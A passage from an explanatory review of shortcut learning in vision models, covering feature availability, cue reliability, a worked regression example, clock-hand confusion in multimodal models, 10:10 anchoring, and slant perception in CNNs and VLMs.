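A theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer suggests why. If all the units are linear, the network can learn only one pattern from these data, and amplifying a feature scales that pattern's contribution without changing its form. With ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the network can learn two patterns. One depends on the overall size of the input, so amplification changes how the two combine. This makes the network more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the amplification and $\mu$ is half the distance between the class averages,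 which grows with predictivity. Since $\mu$ is 1.04 for a predictivity of 0.85 and 1.28 for 0.9, the network becomes more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's amplification is about 1.24 times the other's.

This calculation relies on several approximations, including one for the behaviour of the ReLU units. It gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a deep network.

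Hermann and colleagues also tested a ResNet18 on pictures of a circle and a square. The two features were the shapes' colours, and the availability of each was the area of its shape. The network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Covering part of the background or removing its colour made the networks more accurate on birds in unusual surroundings.

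A drawn line is at a disadvantage by this measure. A 50 by 2 pixel line covers 0.2 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, and the background covers the rest. If the background colour correlated with the angle in the training data, it would be a highly available shortcut. The line's colour covers no more pixels than the line does, but a network can detect it from any small part of the line, whereas a short piece of the line gives only a rough idea of the tilt.

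### Cues that fail some of the time

A cue that always agrees with the label is an extreme case. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how often the cue agreed with the label. They laid one of ten textures over each picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The texture matched the category with a probability $p$ between 10 percent (chance) and 100 percent. In the test pictures, texture and object always disagreed.

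The researchers trained linear probes on the fixed features of seven models or representations, most of them pretrained networks, and also trained a CNN from scratch. The table shows how often each classifier chose the object's category or the texture's. The second column gives the information the texture carries about the label, calculated with their formula.

| Texture matches label | Information | Probe: object | Probe: texture | CNN: object | CNN: texture |
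|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 bits | 57% | 5% | 31% | 7% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 55% | 10% | 24% | 29% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 51% | 18% | 15% | 56% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 45% | 29% | 9% | 75% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 11% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

The probes kept most of their accuracy as long as the texture was wrong in a quarter of the training pictures, but lost it when the texture was always right. The CNNs classified pictures by texture more often than by object, even when the texture was right in only half of the training pictures. The difference is probably because pretrained features already separate the objects, while a network trained from scratch learns the texture first. This is encouraging for pretrained ViTs, which already have orientation-tuned units when they start learning about lines.

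The probe results also show that a linear probe can itself rely on a shortcut. The features contained enough information about the object for the probes to decode it when the texture was unreliable. A probe for angle could likewise use length if the two were correlated in the pictures used to fit it.

Lowering the quality of the training pictures did not help. When the texture remained a perfect cue in the degraded pictures, the probes recognised the object in only 6 percent of the test pictures.

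Early training with an unreliable texture did not keep networks from relying on texture later either. Park and colleagues further trained the CNNs from the first row of the table on pictures in which the texture was a strong cue. The networks classified by texture 83 percent of the time after a single pass, and always did after 48 passes. The experiment used object categories and artificial textures, but it suggests that a network pretrained on varied pictures could quickly pick up a shortcut if the lines used for fine-tuning contain one.

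### An angle estimated from geometry and length

A classifier that follows the wrong cue gives the wrong label, but a network that estimates angles can mix the cues, as in the earlier example with fixed weights. A small regression example shows how training sets those weights and what happens when the correlation changes.

Suppose that the angles of the training lines vary around their average with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 degrees, and that all of them lie well within a half turn, so wrap-around plays no role. Let $\theta$ be a line's difference from the average angle. The model has two inputs:

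- A geometric reading $g = \theta + e$, where $e$ is random noise with standard deviation $s$.
- The line's length $\ell$, rescaled to have the same average and standard deviation as $\theta$. In training, its correlation with the angle is $\rho$.

The noise is independent of both angle and length. (In a real picture, longer lines would have less noise, which this example ignores.) The model's estimate is $\hat\theta = a g + b\ell$, and least squares chooses the weights with the smallest average squared error. At that point, the remaining error is uncorrelated with either input, which gives two equations:

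$$a(\sigma^2+s^2) + b\rho\sigma^2 = \sigma^2, \qquad a\rho\sigma^2 + b\sigma^2 = \rho\sigma^2$$

The second equation gives $b = \rho(1-a)$. Substituting this into the first gives

$$a = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2}{(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2+s^2}, \qquad b = \frac{\rho s^2}{(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2+s^2}$$

The term $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$ is the variance in the angle that remains once the length is known. The weights therefore depend on whether the length or the geometric reading leaves more uncertainty about the angle. If length and angle are unrelated, as in Bahador's pictures of single lines, $\rho$ is zero and length gets no weight.

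Now let the correlation change to $r$ in the test pictures, while everything else stays the same. The average squared error becomes

$$(1-a)^2\sigma^2\,(1+\rho^2-2\rho r) + a^2s^2$$

The table gives its square root, the typical error, for a training correlation of 0.9. The geometry-only column shows the error of a model trained on lines of random length, and that error is the same whatever the correlation in the test.

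| Noise $s$ | Weight on geometry | Weight on length | Geometry only | Test correlation 0.9 | Test correlation 0 | Test correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.0° | 1.9° | 2.3° | 2.7° |
| 10° | 0.43 | 0.51 | 8.9° | 6.6° | 15.9° | 21.5° |
| 20° | 0.16 | 0.76 | 14.1° | 8.0° | 22.8° | 31.3° |

With 10 degrees of noise, using the length reduces the error from 8.9 to 6.6 degrees if the correlation holds. If the correlation reverses, the error rises to 21.5 degrees, which is worse than the 20-degree error from always answering with the average angle. The two cues then almost cancel. A line 20 degrees steeper than average has an average geometric reading of 20 and an average length of −18, so the average estimate is 0.43 × 20 − 0.51 × 18, or about −0.6 degrees relative to the average angle.

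With only 2 degrees of noise, the same correlation in training does little harm, because the model hardly needs the length. A strong shortcut therefore requires both a correlation in the training data and geometry that is hard to read accurately. Blurring the training pictures or making the lines fainter would make a model rely more on the shortcut.

If length predicts the angle perfectly, $\rho$ is 1 and any noise, however small, leaves the geometry with no weight. Without noise, both formulas become zero divided by zero, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. This is the situation in WCST-ML, where the data can't determine which cue a network should use, and the choice may depend on the cues' complexity or availability.

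### Why an ordinary test set rewards the shortcut

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse the same problem for inputs with many dimensions, such as all the pixels of an object and its background. To measure shortcut use, they combine the background of one picture with the object of an unrelated picture, and calculate the covariance between the model's answer and the label of the background's original picture. If the model ignores the background, the covariance is zero.

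In the example above, with 10 degrees of noise, the swap would give a line the length of another, unrelated line. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the angle gives $b\rho$, or 0.46, so the answer rises by 0.46 degrees on average for each degree the other line is steeper.

Bombari and Mondelli first prove that ordinary linear regression learns no shortcut on average. Their result differs from the example because their model receives the core feature without noise, so the shortcut adds no information.

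This changes with *ridge regularisation*, a common technique that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty favours spreading weight over correlated features. If two features are nearly identical, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give almost the same answers as weights of 1 and 0, but their squares sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

With enough training data, a small penalty on the weights lowers the error on new pictures of the same kind but also increases the use of the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli prove that at the penalty with the lowest error, the model uses the shortcut, and that this use is still growing as the penalty increases. A researcher who chooses the penalty with the lowest error on an ordinary validation set will therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut. A very large penalty shrinks all the weights, which removes the shortcut but makes the answers useless.

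The theory also links the size of the effect to how simple the shortcut is. A shortcut is simplest when most of its variation follows a few patterns, as with a uniform background colour, which changes all its pixels together. This simplicity resembles availability in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, although they found linear networks relatively unbiased. The two results are compatible because a penalty on the weights makes scale matter. A strongly amplified feature needs only a small weight, so using it incurs a smaller penalty.

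Large networks may behave as though they had such a penalty even without one. Bombari and Mondelli show this for a network whose first layer is random and fixed, with many more units than training examples. In their experiments, an ordinary two-layer network trained with almost no regularisation also used the shortcut. So a real network might still use line length even if the geometric evidence had no noise.

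### Spurious correlations with a continuous target

In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the general problem *deep spurious regression*. In the training data, the target is a continuous quantity correlated with an attribute such as colour, and some combinations of target and attribute are rare or missing. The goal is to do well on a test set in which all combinations are equally common.

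In their example task, a model predicted the angle of a rotated handwritten 2 on a red, blue or green background. Most training digits on each background colour had angles within a certain range. For comparison, the researchers made a classification task with the same imbalance, in which the model identified the digit. The classifier was either nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given combination of digit and colour. In the rotation task, errors grew gradually as the angle moved away from the usual range for that colour.

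As in the worked example, the errors may be gradual because the network averages a geometric reading with the usual angle for the background colour. Its error would then be proportional to the difference between the two. If colour had a weight of 0.5, the estimate for a digit 40 degrees from the usual angle would be off by 20 degrees on average. This explanation doesn't fit the results exactly. The network did well on some rare combinations and failed badly on others, so the number of training pictures for a combination didn't reliably predict its error.

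### Breaking the correlation

A researcher who generates the pictures can avoid this problem by choosing length, colour and every other property independently of the angle. Doing so for only some of the pictures also helps. In the example with 10 degrees of noise, giving half of the training lines a random length reduces the correlation from 0.9 to 0.45 and the weight on length from 0.51 to 0.11. The error in the reversed test drops from 21.5 to 10.2 degrees, close to the 8.9 degrees of a model that uses only geometry. The error on training pictures rises from 6.6 to 8.7 degrees, so a researcher who looked only at those would think the change had made the model worse.

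Varying a property also makes the model familiar with more of its values, which probably helped VGG19 in Haehn and colleagues' length test.

A researcher working with existing photographs can instead give more weight to the exceptions. Suppose only 5 percent of lines have a random length. Giving each of them 19 times the weight of the others has the same effect on the correlation as making half of the lines random. But the result then depends heavily on a few pictures. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 10,000 pictures weighted this way are equivalent to only about 1,900 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't help if there are no exceptions.

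Xu and colleagues' method is meant to make such weights less erratic. It divides the target into bins and counts the training examples for each combination of bin and attribute. It then smooths the counts across neighbouring bins and across similar attributes, and gives more weight to examples with low smoothed counts. Suppose a bin contains 2 examples with a red background and 50 with a blue one, and the method mixes 70 percent of the red count with 30 percent of the blue. The smoothed count for red is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 16.4, so the two red examples get extra weight, but much less than a count of 2 would give them.

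L-MDS and F-MDS are two ways to decide which attributes are similar. L-MDS compares how the target values are distributed for each attribute. F-MDS compares the network's average internal features for each attribute and updates these averages during training. The researchers also tested a combination of the two.

Their main benchmarks don't include an angle task. The table shows mean absolute error on balanced test sets for the best of the three versions of their method and the best of the other methods they tried.

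| Target | Attribute | Ordinary training | Xu and colleagues' best | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years, from a face | Ethnicity | 7.39 | 7.22 | 7.23 |
| Temperature, from a webcam picture | Camera | 3.68 | 3.54 | 3.49 |
| Poverty index, from a satellite picture | Country | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.492 |
| Running time of a program in milliseconds | Programming language | 268.7 | 243.4 | 248.2 |

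The new methods improve on ordinary training by 2 to 9 percent. The improvement is larger for rare combinations, reaching 22 percent for running times with few training examples. But simpler methods often come close. For ages, smoothing the counts over neighbouring bins did as well on its own, and for running times most of the gain came from weighting by the square root of the counts. On combinations with plenty of training data, the new methods were sometimes slightly worse than ordinary training.

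To handle angles, Xu and colleagues' method would need bins that wrap around. It also needs the correlated attribute's value for every training example, so it could correct for a known correlation with line length or background colour, but not for a cue that nobody has noticed, such as the tilted compression grid in Woehrer's rotated photographs.

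## Reading clock hands by length, width and angle

The length and width of an analog clock's hands are legitimate cues for telling them apart, because the hour hand is usually shorter and thicker than the minute hand. But they don't indicate where either hand points. A model that measures both angles correctly can still report a time that is hours off if it mixes up the hands.

### The role of a hand and its angle

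With angles measured clockwise from 12, the hands at $h$ hours and $m$ minutes stand at

$$\theta_{\text{minute}} = 6m, \qquad \theta_{\text{hour}} = 30h + \tfrac{m}{2}$$

degrees, where $h$ is 0 for 12 o'clock. The minute hand moves 6 degrees per minute and the hour hand half a degree. At 4:00, for example, the minute hand is at 0 degrees and the hour hand at 120.

To read the time, a model has to find the angle of each hand and decide which is the hour hand and which is the minute hand. If it swaps them at 4:00, it reads 12:20, which is 3 hours and 40 minutes off, even though both angles are right. A 6-degree error in the minute hand's angle changes the time by only one minute.

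Length can also affect the angle step, because a longer hand gives more evidence of its angle. By the least-squares formula given earlier, halving a hand's length almost triples the error in its angle. But the numerals are 30 degrees apart, so even a short hand normally gives enough evidence to find the right hour.

The angles of the hands also help identify which is the hour hand. The same gears drive both hands, so the hour hand's position between two numerals has to match the minutes. Unlike length and width, which are only conventions of clock design, this relation holds on every working clock.

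### GPT-4.1 and thin hands

Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on generated images of clocks with hour, minute and second hands. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, had consistently failed to read such clocks until it was fine-tuned by the researchers. GPT-4.1 could read them without fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained it on more pictures of clocks.

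They then changed the clocks, giving one set distorted dials, like the melting watches in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and the other normal dials but thinner hands with arrowheads. Afterwards they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 300 new pictures from each set and repeated the test. The table gives the mean error over 150 random times.

| Clock | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
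| Distorted dial | 23 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 minutes | 48 minutes |

Thin hands hurt GPT-4.1's performance more than the distorted dial did, although the distortion looks more drastic to a person. To find out why, Fu and colleagues sorted the model's answers for thin hands by whether it had confused the roles of the hands. They left out six clocks where they couldn't tell what caused the error.

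| Clocks | Number | Hour error before | Minute error before | Hour error after | Minute error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin hands, roles confused | 45 | 84.0° | 80.9° | 66.7° | 58.7° |
| Thin hands, roles correct | 99 | 7.3° | 5.8° | 4.5° | 6.7° |
| Standard hands | 150 | 2.4° | 1.6° | 0° | 1.0° |

The confused clocks were 30 percent of the pictures but produced about 81 percent of the total error in the reported time. Their large angle errors could come from GPT-4.1 swapping the hands rather than misjudging where they pointed. If a model measures both hands perfectly but swaps them, each hand's error equals the angle between them, which averages 90 degrees over random times. The observed errors were close to that, at 84.0 and 80.9 degrees.

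GPT-4.1 still identified the hands' roles correctly on 99 of the 144 clocks, so it could partly tell them apart. Fu and colleagues suggest that it relies too much on thickness to do this, which would be a shortcut for identifying a hand's role, not for estimating its angle. This is plausible, but the new hands differed in both width and tip, so the arrowheads could also have caused the confusion. A more direct test would put length and thickness in conflict, for example with a thick long hand and a thin short hand.

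### How well GPT-4.1 read the angles

Even when the model told the hour and minute hands apart, its errors were about three times as large for thin hands as for standard ones. However, the hour-hand errors exaggerate how badly it judged the angles. All six hour-hand averages match totals that are whole numbers of hours, so Fu and colleagues apparently took the hour from the model's answer and counted 30 degrees for each hour of error. The average of 7.3 degrees for thin hands corresponds to 24 one-hour errors among 99 clocks, and the 2.4 degrees for standard hands to 12 among 150.

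A small misjudgement can cause such an error. At 4:55 the hour hand is at 147.5 degrees, just short of the 5, and a model that matches it to the nearest numeral may answer 5:55. The model could use the minute hand to correct this, because at 5:55 the hour hand would be at 177.5 degrees.

The minute errors are a better measure of angle reading. They rose from 1.6 to 5.8 degrees, or from about a quarter of a minute to about one minute. So changing the hands impaired angle reading, but far less than it impaired identifying which hand was which.

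A control experiment supports this. Fu and colleagues drew clocks with only an hour hand, pointing at each of the 60 minute marks in turn, and asked GPT-4.1 to name the mark. The mean error was 6.5 degrees with the standard hand and 8.1 with the thin one. A single hand can't be mistaken for another, and most of the difference between the two designs disappeared. The researchers infer that confusion about one part of a picture can also impair a model's reading of the rest. They may be right, but the control used an unusual question and only the hour hand, so its errors aren't directly comparable with those on complete clocks.

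### Whether further training repaired it

Fine-tuning helped GPT-4.1 most on the clocks it already read well. It reduced the error by 85 percent on standard clocks, but by only 22 percent on clocks with thin hands. On the 45 clocks where the model had confused the hands' roles, the angle errors fell by about as much as they would if it now assigned the roles correctly on a quarter of the clocks and still swapped them on the rest. On clocks where it had already assigned the roles correctly, the minute error rose slightly.

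IEEE Spectrum's report on this research adds that performance dropped again on a new collection of clock images. The training set was small, at 300 pictures per design, so the result doesn't rule out that training could teach a model to read unfamiliar hands.

An older, specialised network had much more varied training. Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021), in *It's About Time*, generated an unlimited supply of clocks, varying the length, thickness and colour of each hand and the presence and size of arrowheads. They also warped the pictures to imitate different viewpoints, which change the apparent angles. One CNN straightened the dial, and another chose among the 720 possible times. After further training on time-lapse videos of real clocks, the system got the hour right and the minutes within one for between 77 and 80 percent of clocks in three collections of photographs and film stills.

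A hand-written program that searched for edges and straight lines scored only 8 to 10 percent on the same collections. It worked from the geometry, but shadows, reflections and unusual designs caused errors.

The form of the answer also affected accuracy. Before the video training, the network that chose among 720 times was right on 59.6 percent of clocks in one collection, while versions that answered with numbers were right on at most 5.4 percent. Yang and colleagues think training penalized those versions too little for small errors. The jump from 59 minutes to 0 may also have contributed, as with the label codes discussed earlier.

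### Why 10:31 cannot be 6:51

Yang and colleagues show a clock at 10:31 that their network misread as 6:51. The hands had similar lengths, and the network swapped them. The misreading is impossible because at 6:51 the hour hand would be almost at the 7, but the hand that the network took for the hour hand was just past the 6.

At 10:31 the minute hand is at 6 × 31 = 186 degrees, just past the 6. The hour hand is at 300 + 15.5 = 315.5 degrees, halfway between the 10 and the 11. The swapped reading is 6:51, with the hand at 186 degrees taken as the hour hand. But at 6:51 the hour hand would be at 180 + 25.5 = 205.5 degrees, close to the 7.

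| Reading | Where the hour hand should be | Where the supposed hour hand is | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:31 | 315.5° | 315.5° | 0° |
| 6:51, the network's answer | 205.5° | 186° | 19.5° |
| 5:53, the best-fitting swapped time | 176.5° | 186° | 9.5° |

Yang and colleagues make the same argument in words, noting that people can tell that the hand near the 6 is not an hour hand at 6:51. They conclude that their network cannot yet reason at this level. The network chooses among 720 times, so its answer is always a possible time, but it may not fit both hands in the picture.

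The check works for any clock. The hour hand should be past a numeral by one-twelfth of the minute hand's angle. If it isn't, the hands have probably been mixed up.

How well the angles show which hand is which depends on the time. If the hands are swapped, the supposed hour hand is between 0 and 15 degrees from the nearest position that fits the supposed minute hand. This mismatch is spread evenly over that range, so it averages 7.5 degrees and is below 3 degrees for a fifth of all times. At 10:10, for instance, the hour hand is at 305 degrees and the minute hand is at 60. Swapping them gives 1:51, when the hour hand should be at 55.5 degrees, only 4.5 degrees away. At 132 moments in every twelve hours, the swapped reading fits perfectly, and only the hands' appearance can show which is which.

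A model therefore has to measure the hour hand to within a few degrees to use the check reliably. GPT-4.1's errors on clocks with a single hour hand were about as large as the average mismatch, so the check would often have failed even if the model had used it.

### Clocks drawn by patients

The check also assumes that the clock works. Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to read scans of clocks that patients drew in a cognitive test (*A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*). Of the 130 errors on these pages, 40 came from drawings whose two hands were about the same length.

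In one example the hands pointed at 12 and 4. The human annotators read 12:20, and the model read 4:00. The model's answer fits the formulas better, because at 12:20 the hour hand should be 10 degrees past the 12. But someone drawing a clock by hand may well point the hour hand straight at the 12, so the annotators could still be right.

Another 15 errors involved misplaced numerals, which create a natural cue conflict. On one drawing, the 4 was at the bottom and the 8 at the top left. The time according to the numerals was 8:20, but the model answered 10:30, which the same angles would show on a normal dial, so it evidently relied on the angles there. The analysis covers only errors, and an answer that followed the numerals would have counted as correct, so how often the model relied on angles in general is unknown.

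### Training against swapped hands

In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks at a requested time. It sometimes drew the right two angles but swapped the hour and minute hands. The researchers therefore added a training penalty that compares the generator's error under the correct assignment of hands with its error under the swapped one, and rewards a larger improvement for the correct one.

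This raised the share of correct readings by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the gain could come from longer training, since the penalty was part of an additional training phase. Güzelant and colleagues report that *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used swapped hands in a similar way to train clock-reading models.

### The habit of answering 10:10

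Some models barely used the hands. In *Lost in Time*, Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025) tested seven VLMs on 62 clocks, including some with Roman numerals, arrow-shaped hands or no second hand. Gemini 2.0 did best, giving the exact time on 14 clocks (22.6 percent), while GPT-4o was right on five. Stylised hands made the errors worse, and leaving out the second hand didn't help.

On a 12-hour dial, random guesses are off by three hours on average, or 10,800 seconds. Llama 3.2-Vision, Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-V had mean errors between 10,826 and 11,168 seconds, so they did no better than guessing. Always giving the same answer would produce a similar error, and Qwen2-VL came close to doing that. It answered 10:10 on five of Saxena and colleagues' six example clocks, none of which showed that time.

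In two other examples, the models seem to have swapped the hands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a clock with arrow-shaped hands as 10:35 when it showed 6:50, and swapping the hands gives 10:34. Gemini 2.0 read 8:16 as 2:42, and reading the hour hand as the minute hand gives 41 minutes.

*Anchoring* means giving the same few round answers whatever the picture shows. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a later and larger model, answered 10:10 for 73 percent of photographed clocks and 51 percent of generated ones. GPT-5 did so for more than 20 percent of the photographed clocks. Advertisements usually set watches to 10:10, so training pictures probably show this time far more often than others. Some of the photographed clocks may show 10:10 for the same reason, which would make a few of those answers correct.

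### Short hands and distant numerals

*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a post on the blog synthsentience, reports that length can affect the angle-reading step itself. VLMs read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels, but accuracy fell sharply when the tip stopped short of them. This would make the shorter hour hand harder to read than the minute hand.

Weaker evidence probably doesn't explain such a collapse, because extending a line outward doesn't change its angle. The models may instead use the tip's position as a substitute for the hand's direction, matching the hand to the numeral nearest its tip, which works only if the tip is close to a numeral. Lengthening the hour hand at a fixed angle, with no other hand on the dial, would test this without changing the hand's role.

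### Clock reading by 2026 models

In ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, models decide whether a clock shows a valid time and, if it does, read it. At the benchmark's release in September 2025, the best model scored 13.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. A later leaderboard, which includes no 2026 models, lists Qwen 3-VL at 39.4 percent and people at 90.7 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the top model at 50.1 percent, and Halfbuilt (2026), a blog, identifies that model as GPT-5.4.

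More reasoning in text did not seem to help. On that leaderboard, the "thinking" version of Qwen 3-VL scored 14.4 percent, far below the ordinary version. GPT-5 scored 11.1 percent at its high reasoning setting, while GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8 percent.

Newer models have read the clocks that Güzelant and colleagues generated. An answer counted as correct if both hands were within 6 degrees of their positions at the time requested from the generator.

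| Reader | Quarter hours | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Yang and colleagues' network | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| People, on 100 of the pictures | 75.3% | – |

These figures combine the errors of the generator and the reader, since a correct reading of a wrongly drawn clock counts as wrong. The human result suggests that about a quarter of the clocks were wrong or unreadable, so GPT-5.6 was close to the best possible score on quarter hours. Both VLMs did much worse at other times, but the 2021 network did just as well, so the generated clocks were probably just as accurate at those times and the VLMs had more trouble reading them. Rounding could explain part of this, because a model that rounds to the nearest five minutes is right on every quarter hour but can be off by 12 degrees at other times.

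Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, partly avoided the role problem by having GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 report separately where the shorter and the longer hand pointed. Image generators produced the clocks in October 2026. The two models' readings led to the same verdict, such as "correct", "10:10" or "hands swapped", on 96 percent of the dials.

The high agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because nobody had checked a random sample of the agreed readings by hand. The task was also lenient, since the minute hand could be 30 degrees off and still count as correct, and many of the dials showed 10:10. The prompts had requested a short, thick hour hand and a long, thin minute hand, so the agreement doesn't show which hand these models would take as the hour hand if length and width conflicted.

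## Surface slant, tilted triangles and distance

In a photo of a clock taken from the side, the hands appear at different angles than they do on the dial itself, which is why Yang and colleagues' system straightened the dial before reading it. The angle at which a surface tilts away from the viewer isn't directly visible in a picture, so an observer has to infer it from cues such as how a pattern shrinks with distance, and those cues can mislead.

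### Slant and texture

*Slant* is the angle between a surface and a plane that faces the viewer squarely, so a wall seen head-on has a slant of 0 degrees. Polka dots on a receding wall look smaller and narrower towards its far end. This gradual change in a pattern across the picture is a *texture gradient*. The *field of view* is the angle that the picture spans at the camera.

The experiments on slant use pictures of two flat, dotted walls that meet at a vertical fold, like a half-open book. The fold points towards the viewer (convex) or away (concave). The *physical slant* $\rho$ is the slant of each wall relative to the plane that faces the camera. The *optical slant* $\sigma$ is measured instead against a plane at right angles to the line of sight to the middle of the wall. Each wall fills half the field of view $F$, so its middle lies $F/4$ to the side of the centre, and

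$$\rho = \sigma + \tfrac{F}{4}\ \text{(concave)}, \qquad \rho = \sigma - \tfrac{F}{4}\ \text{(convex)}$$

With an optical slant of 40 degrees and a field of view of 60 degrees, the physical slant is 55 degrees for a concave fold and 25 degrees for a convex one.

A single dot is enough to find the optical slant, because a small round dot looks like an ellipse whose width is $\cos\sigma$ times its height. Finding the physical slant also requires the field of view and the sign of the fold, which can be found from how dot size changes across the wall. Under perspective, dots at the outer edge are $1 - \tan\rho\,\tan(F/2)$ times as tall as those at the fold if it is convex, and $1 + \tan\rho\,\tan(F/2)$ times as tall if it is concave. In the example, these ratios are 0.73 and 1.82. With a field of view of 5 degrees and the same optical slant, they are 0.96 and 1.04, so a dot ten pixels tall at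 the fold would differ in height by less than half a pixel at the outer edge. With such weak evidence, errors about the sign are to be expected at small fields of view.

### CNNs trained with and without labels

People's judgements of such pictures are biased. In experiments that James Todd and colleagues published in 2005, convex folds looked steeper than concave ones of equal slant. The walls also looked steeper with larger fields of view and more regular patterns. At small fields of view, people confused convex and concave folds. *On Human-like Biases in Convolutional Neural Networks for the Perception of Slant* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study from Brown University, tested whether CNNs have the same biases. It used 2,000 rendered pictures, each 256 pixels square, with optical slants from 25 to 60 degrees and fields of view from 5 to 60 degrees.

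Some of the networks learned without labels, by compressing each picture into 64 numbers and reconstructing it from them. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to those numbers to separate convex from concave folds. They used a picture's distance from the classifier's boundary as a stand-in for perceived slant.

These unsupervised networks reproduced the human biases. With the main design, the classifier identified the sign of the fold in 96.4 percent of test pictures and erred only at fields of view of 25 degrees or less. The distance from the boundary was larger for convex folds and grew almost linearly with the field of view. Three other designs gave similar results. More regular patterns also increased the distance, except in the main design, where direct connections let fine detail bypass the 64 numbers.

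The supervised networks, which learned from correct labels, showed no such biases. Those trained on the slant made no significant average error in either direction, and those trained on the sign were always right. This is unsurprising, since training penalised biased answers and the test pictures were the same kind as the training pictures. But it shows that the dots contain enough information to work out the physical slant.

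The geometry may explain why convex folds seemed steeper to the unsupervised networks. If a network represents optical slant, a wall with a physical slant of 40 degrees, seen with a 40-degree field of view, counts as 50 degrees when convex and 30 when concave. The effect of the field of view could come from the measure itself, because a wider view makes convex and concave folds easier to tell apart. This moves pictures away from the boundary whether or not the network represents them as steeper. Wang and colleagues also point out that every picture had the same size in pixels, so a wider view squeezed a stronger gradient into the same space. In Todd's experiments, the viewing distance matched the camera.

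None of these biases is a shortcut in the sense used here, because the unsupervised networks had no right answer to predict during training.

### VLMs that answer 0 or 45 degrees

Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, gave similar pictures to VLMs. They used twelve random dot patterns for each combination of ten optical slants, ten fields of view and two signs, which gave 2,000 training pictures and 400 test pictures. The models had to give the slant as a number from −90 to 90, negative for concave folds and positive for convex ones.

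The researchers varied the prompt widely. Some versions used everyday words such as "valley" and "ridge", and others used technical terms. Some explained how slant distorts the dots, required a fixed output format or included four example pictures with their correct slants, and one described the human biases.

None of this helped consistently. Across six families of openly available models, including Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen2.5-VL, most answers fell on a few values, typically 0, 45 or −45. A single value often made up more than half of a model's answers. Moondream, a small model, repeatedly gave −23, the number in the prompt's example of a valid answer. When the researchers asked only whether the fold was a valley or a ridge, the models were right about 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

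Twelve more recent models had the same problem. Qwen3.6-35B answered 0 for 274 of the 400 pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45 for 301. GPT-5.4's answers varied more but were still inaccurate. The true slant explained at most 16 percent of the variation in any model's answers, and 4 percent on average.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B's mean error was 48.3 degrees. Always answering 0 would have done about as well, with a mean error of 42.5 degrees if all 200 combinations are equally common.

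### What fine-tuning changed

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the training pictures with the low-rank method that Bahador used for lines. The table shows the model's answers on the 400 test pictures.

| Passes through the training data | Mean error | Pictures given the most common answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.3° | 208 | 3 |
| 3 | 18.9° | 114 | 38 |
| 10 | 5.6° | 30 | 70 |
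| 100 | 4.7° | 10 | 171 |

It also identified the sign of the fold in 96.8 percent of pictures, compared with about 86 percent for people. The answers still form clusters, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning reduces anchoring but doesn't remove it.

Some clustering is to be expected, however, because the training labels took only 200 different values and the model learned to write those values as text. The counts also imply that every combination of slant, field of view and sign in the test had appeared in training with different dots. The model could therefore have learned to recognise 200 kinds of picture rather than a general rule for slant. Testing it on slants between the training values would show which it had learned.

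### Whether anchoring is a shortcut

Anchored answers hardly depend on the picture, so anchoring is better described as a failure to use the picture than as a shortcut. The preferred value changed with the prompt and even with the software that ran the model, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B produced different anchors on two different systems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models favour round numbers because these are common in text, which resembles the tendency to read clocks as 10:10. A direct check would be to send the same prompts with a blank picture and compare the answers.

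Linear probes on the output of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's vision encoder, which feeds the language model, explained 98.8 percent of the variation in optical slant and identified the sign of the fold 96 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents the geometry but the language model fails to express it.

Their evidence is weaker for physical slant. To show that a simple readout could recover it, they fitted linear probes to the encoder outputs of three VLMs, with these results:

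| Readout | Variation explained | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 83% | 14.5° |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89% | 10.2° |
| PaliGemma-3B | 89% | 10.5° |
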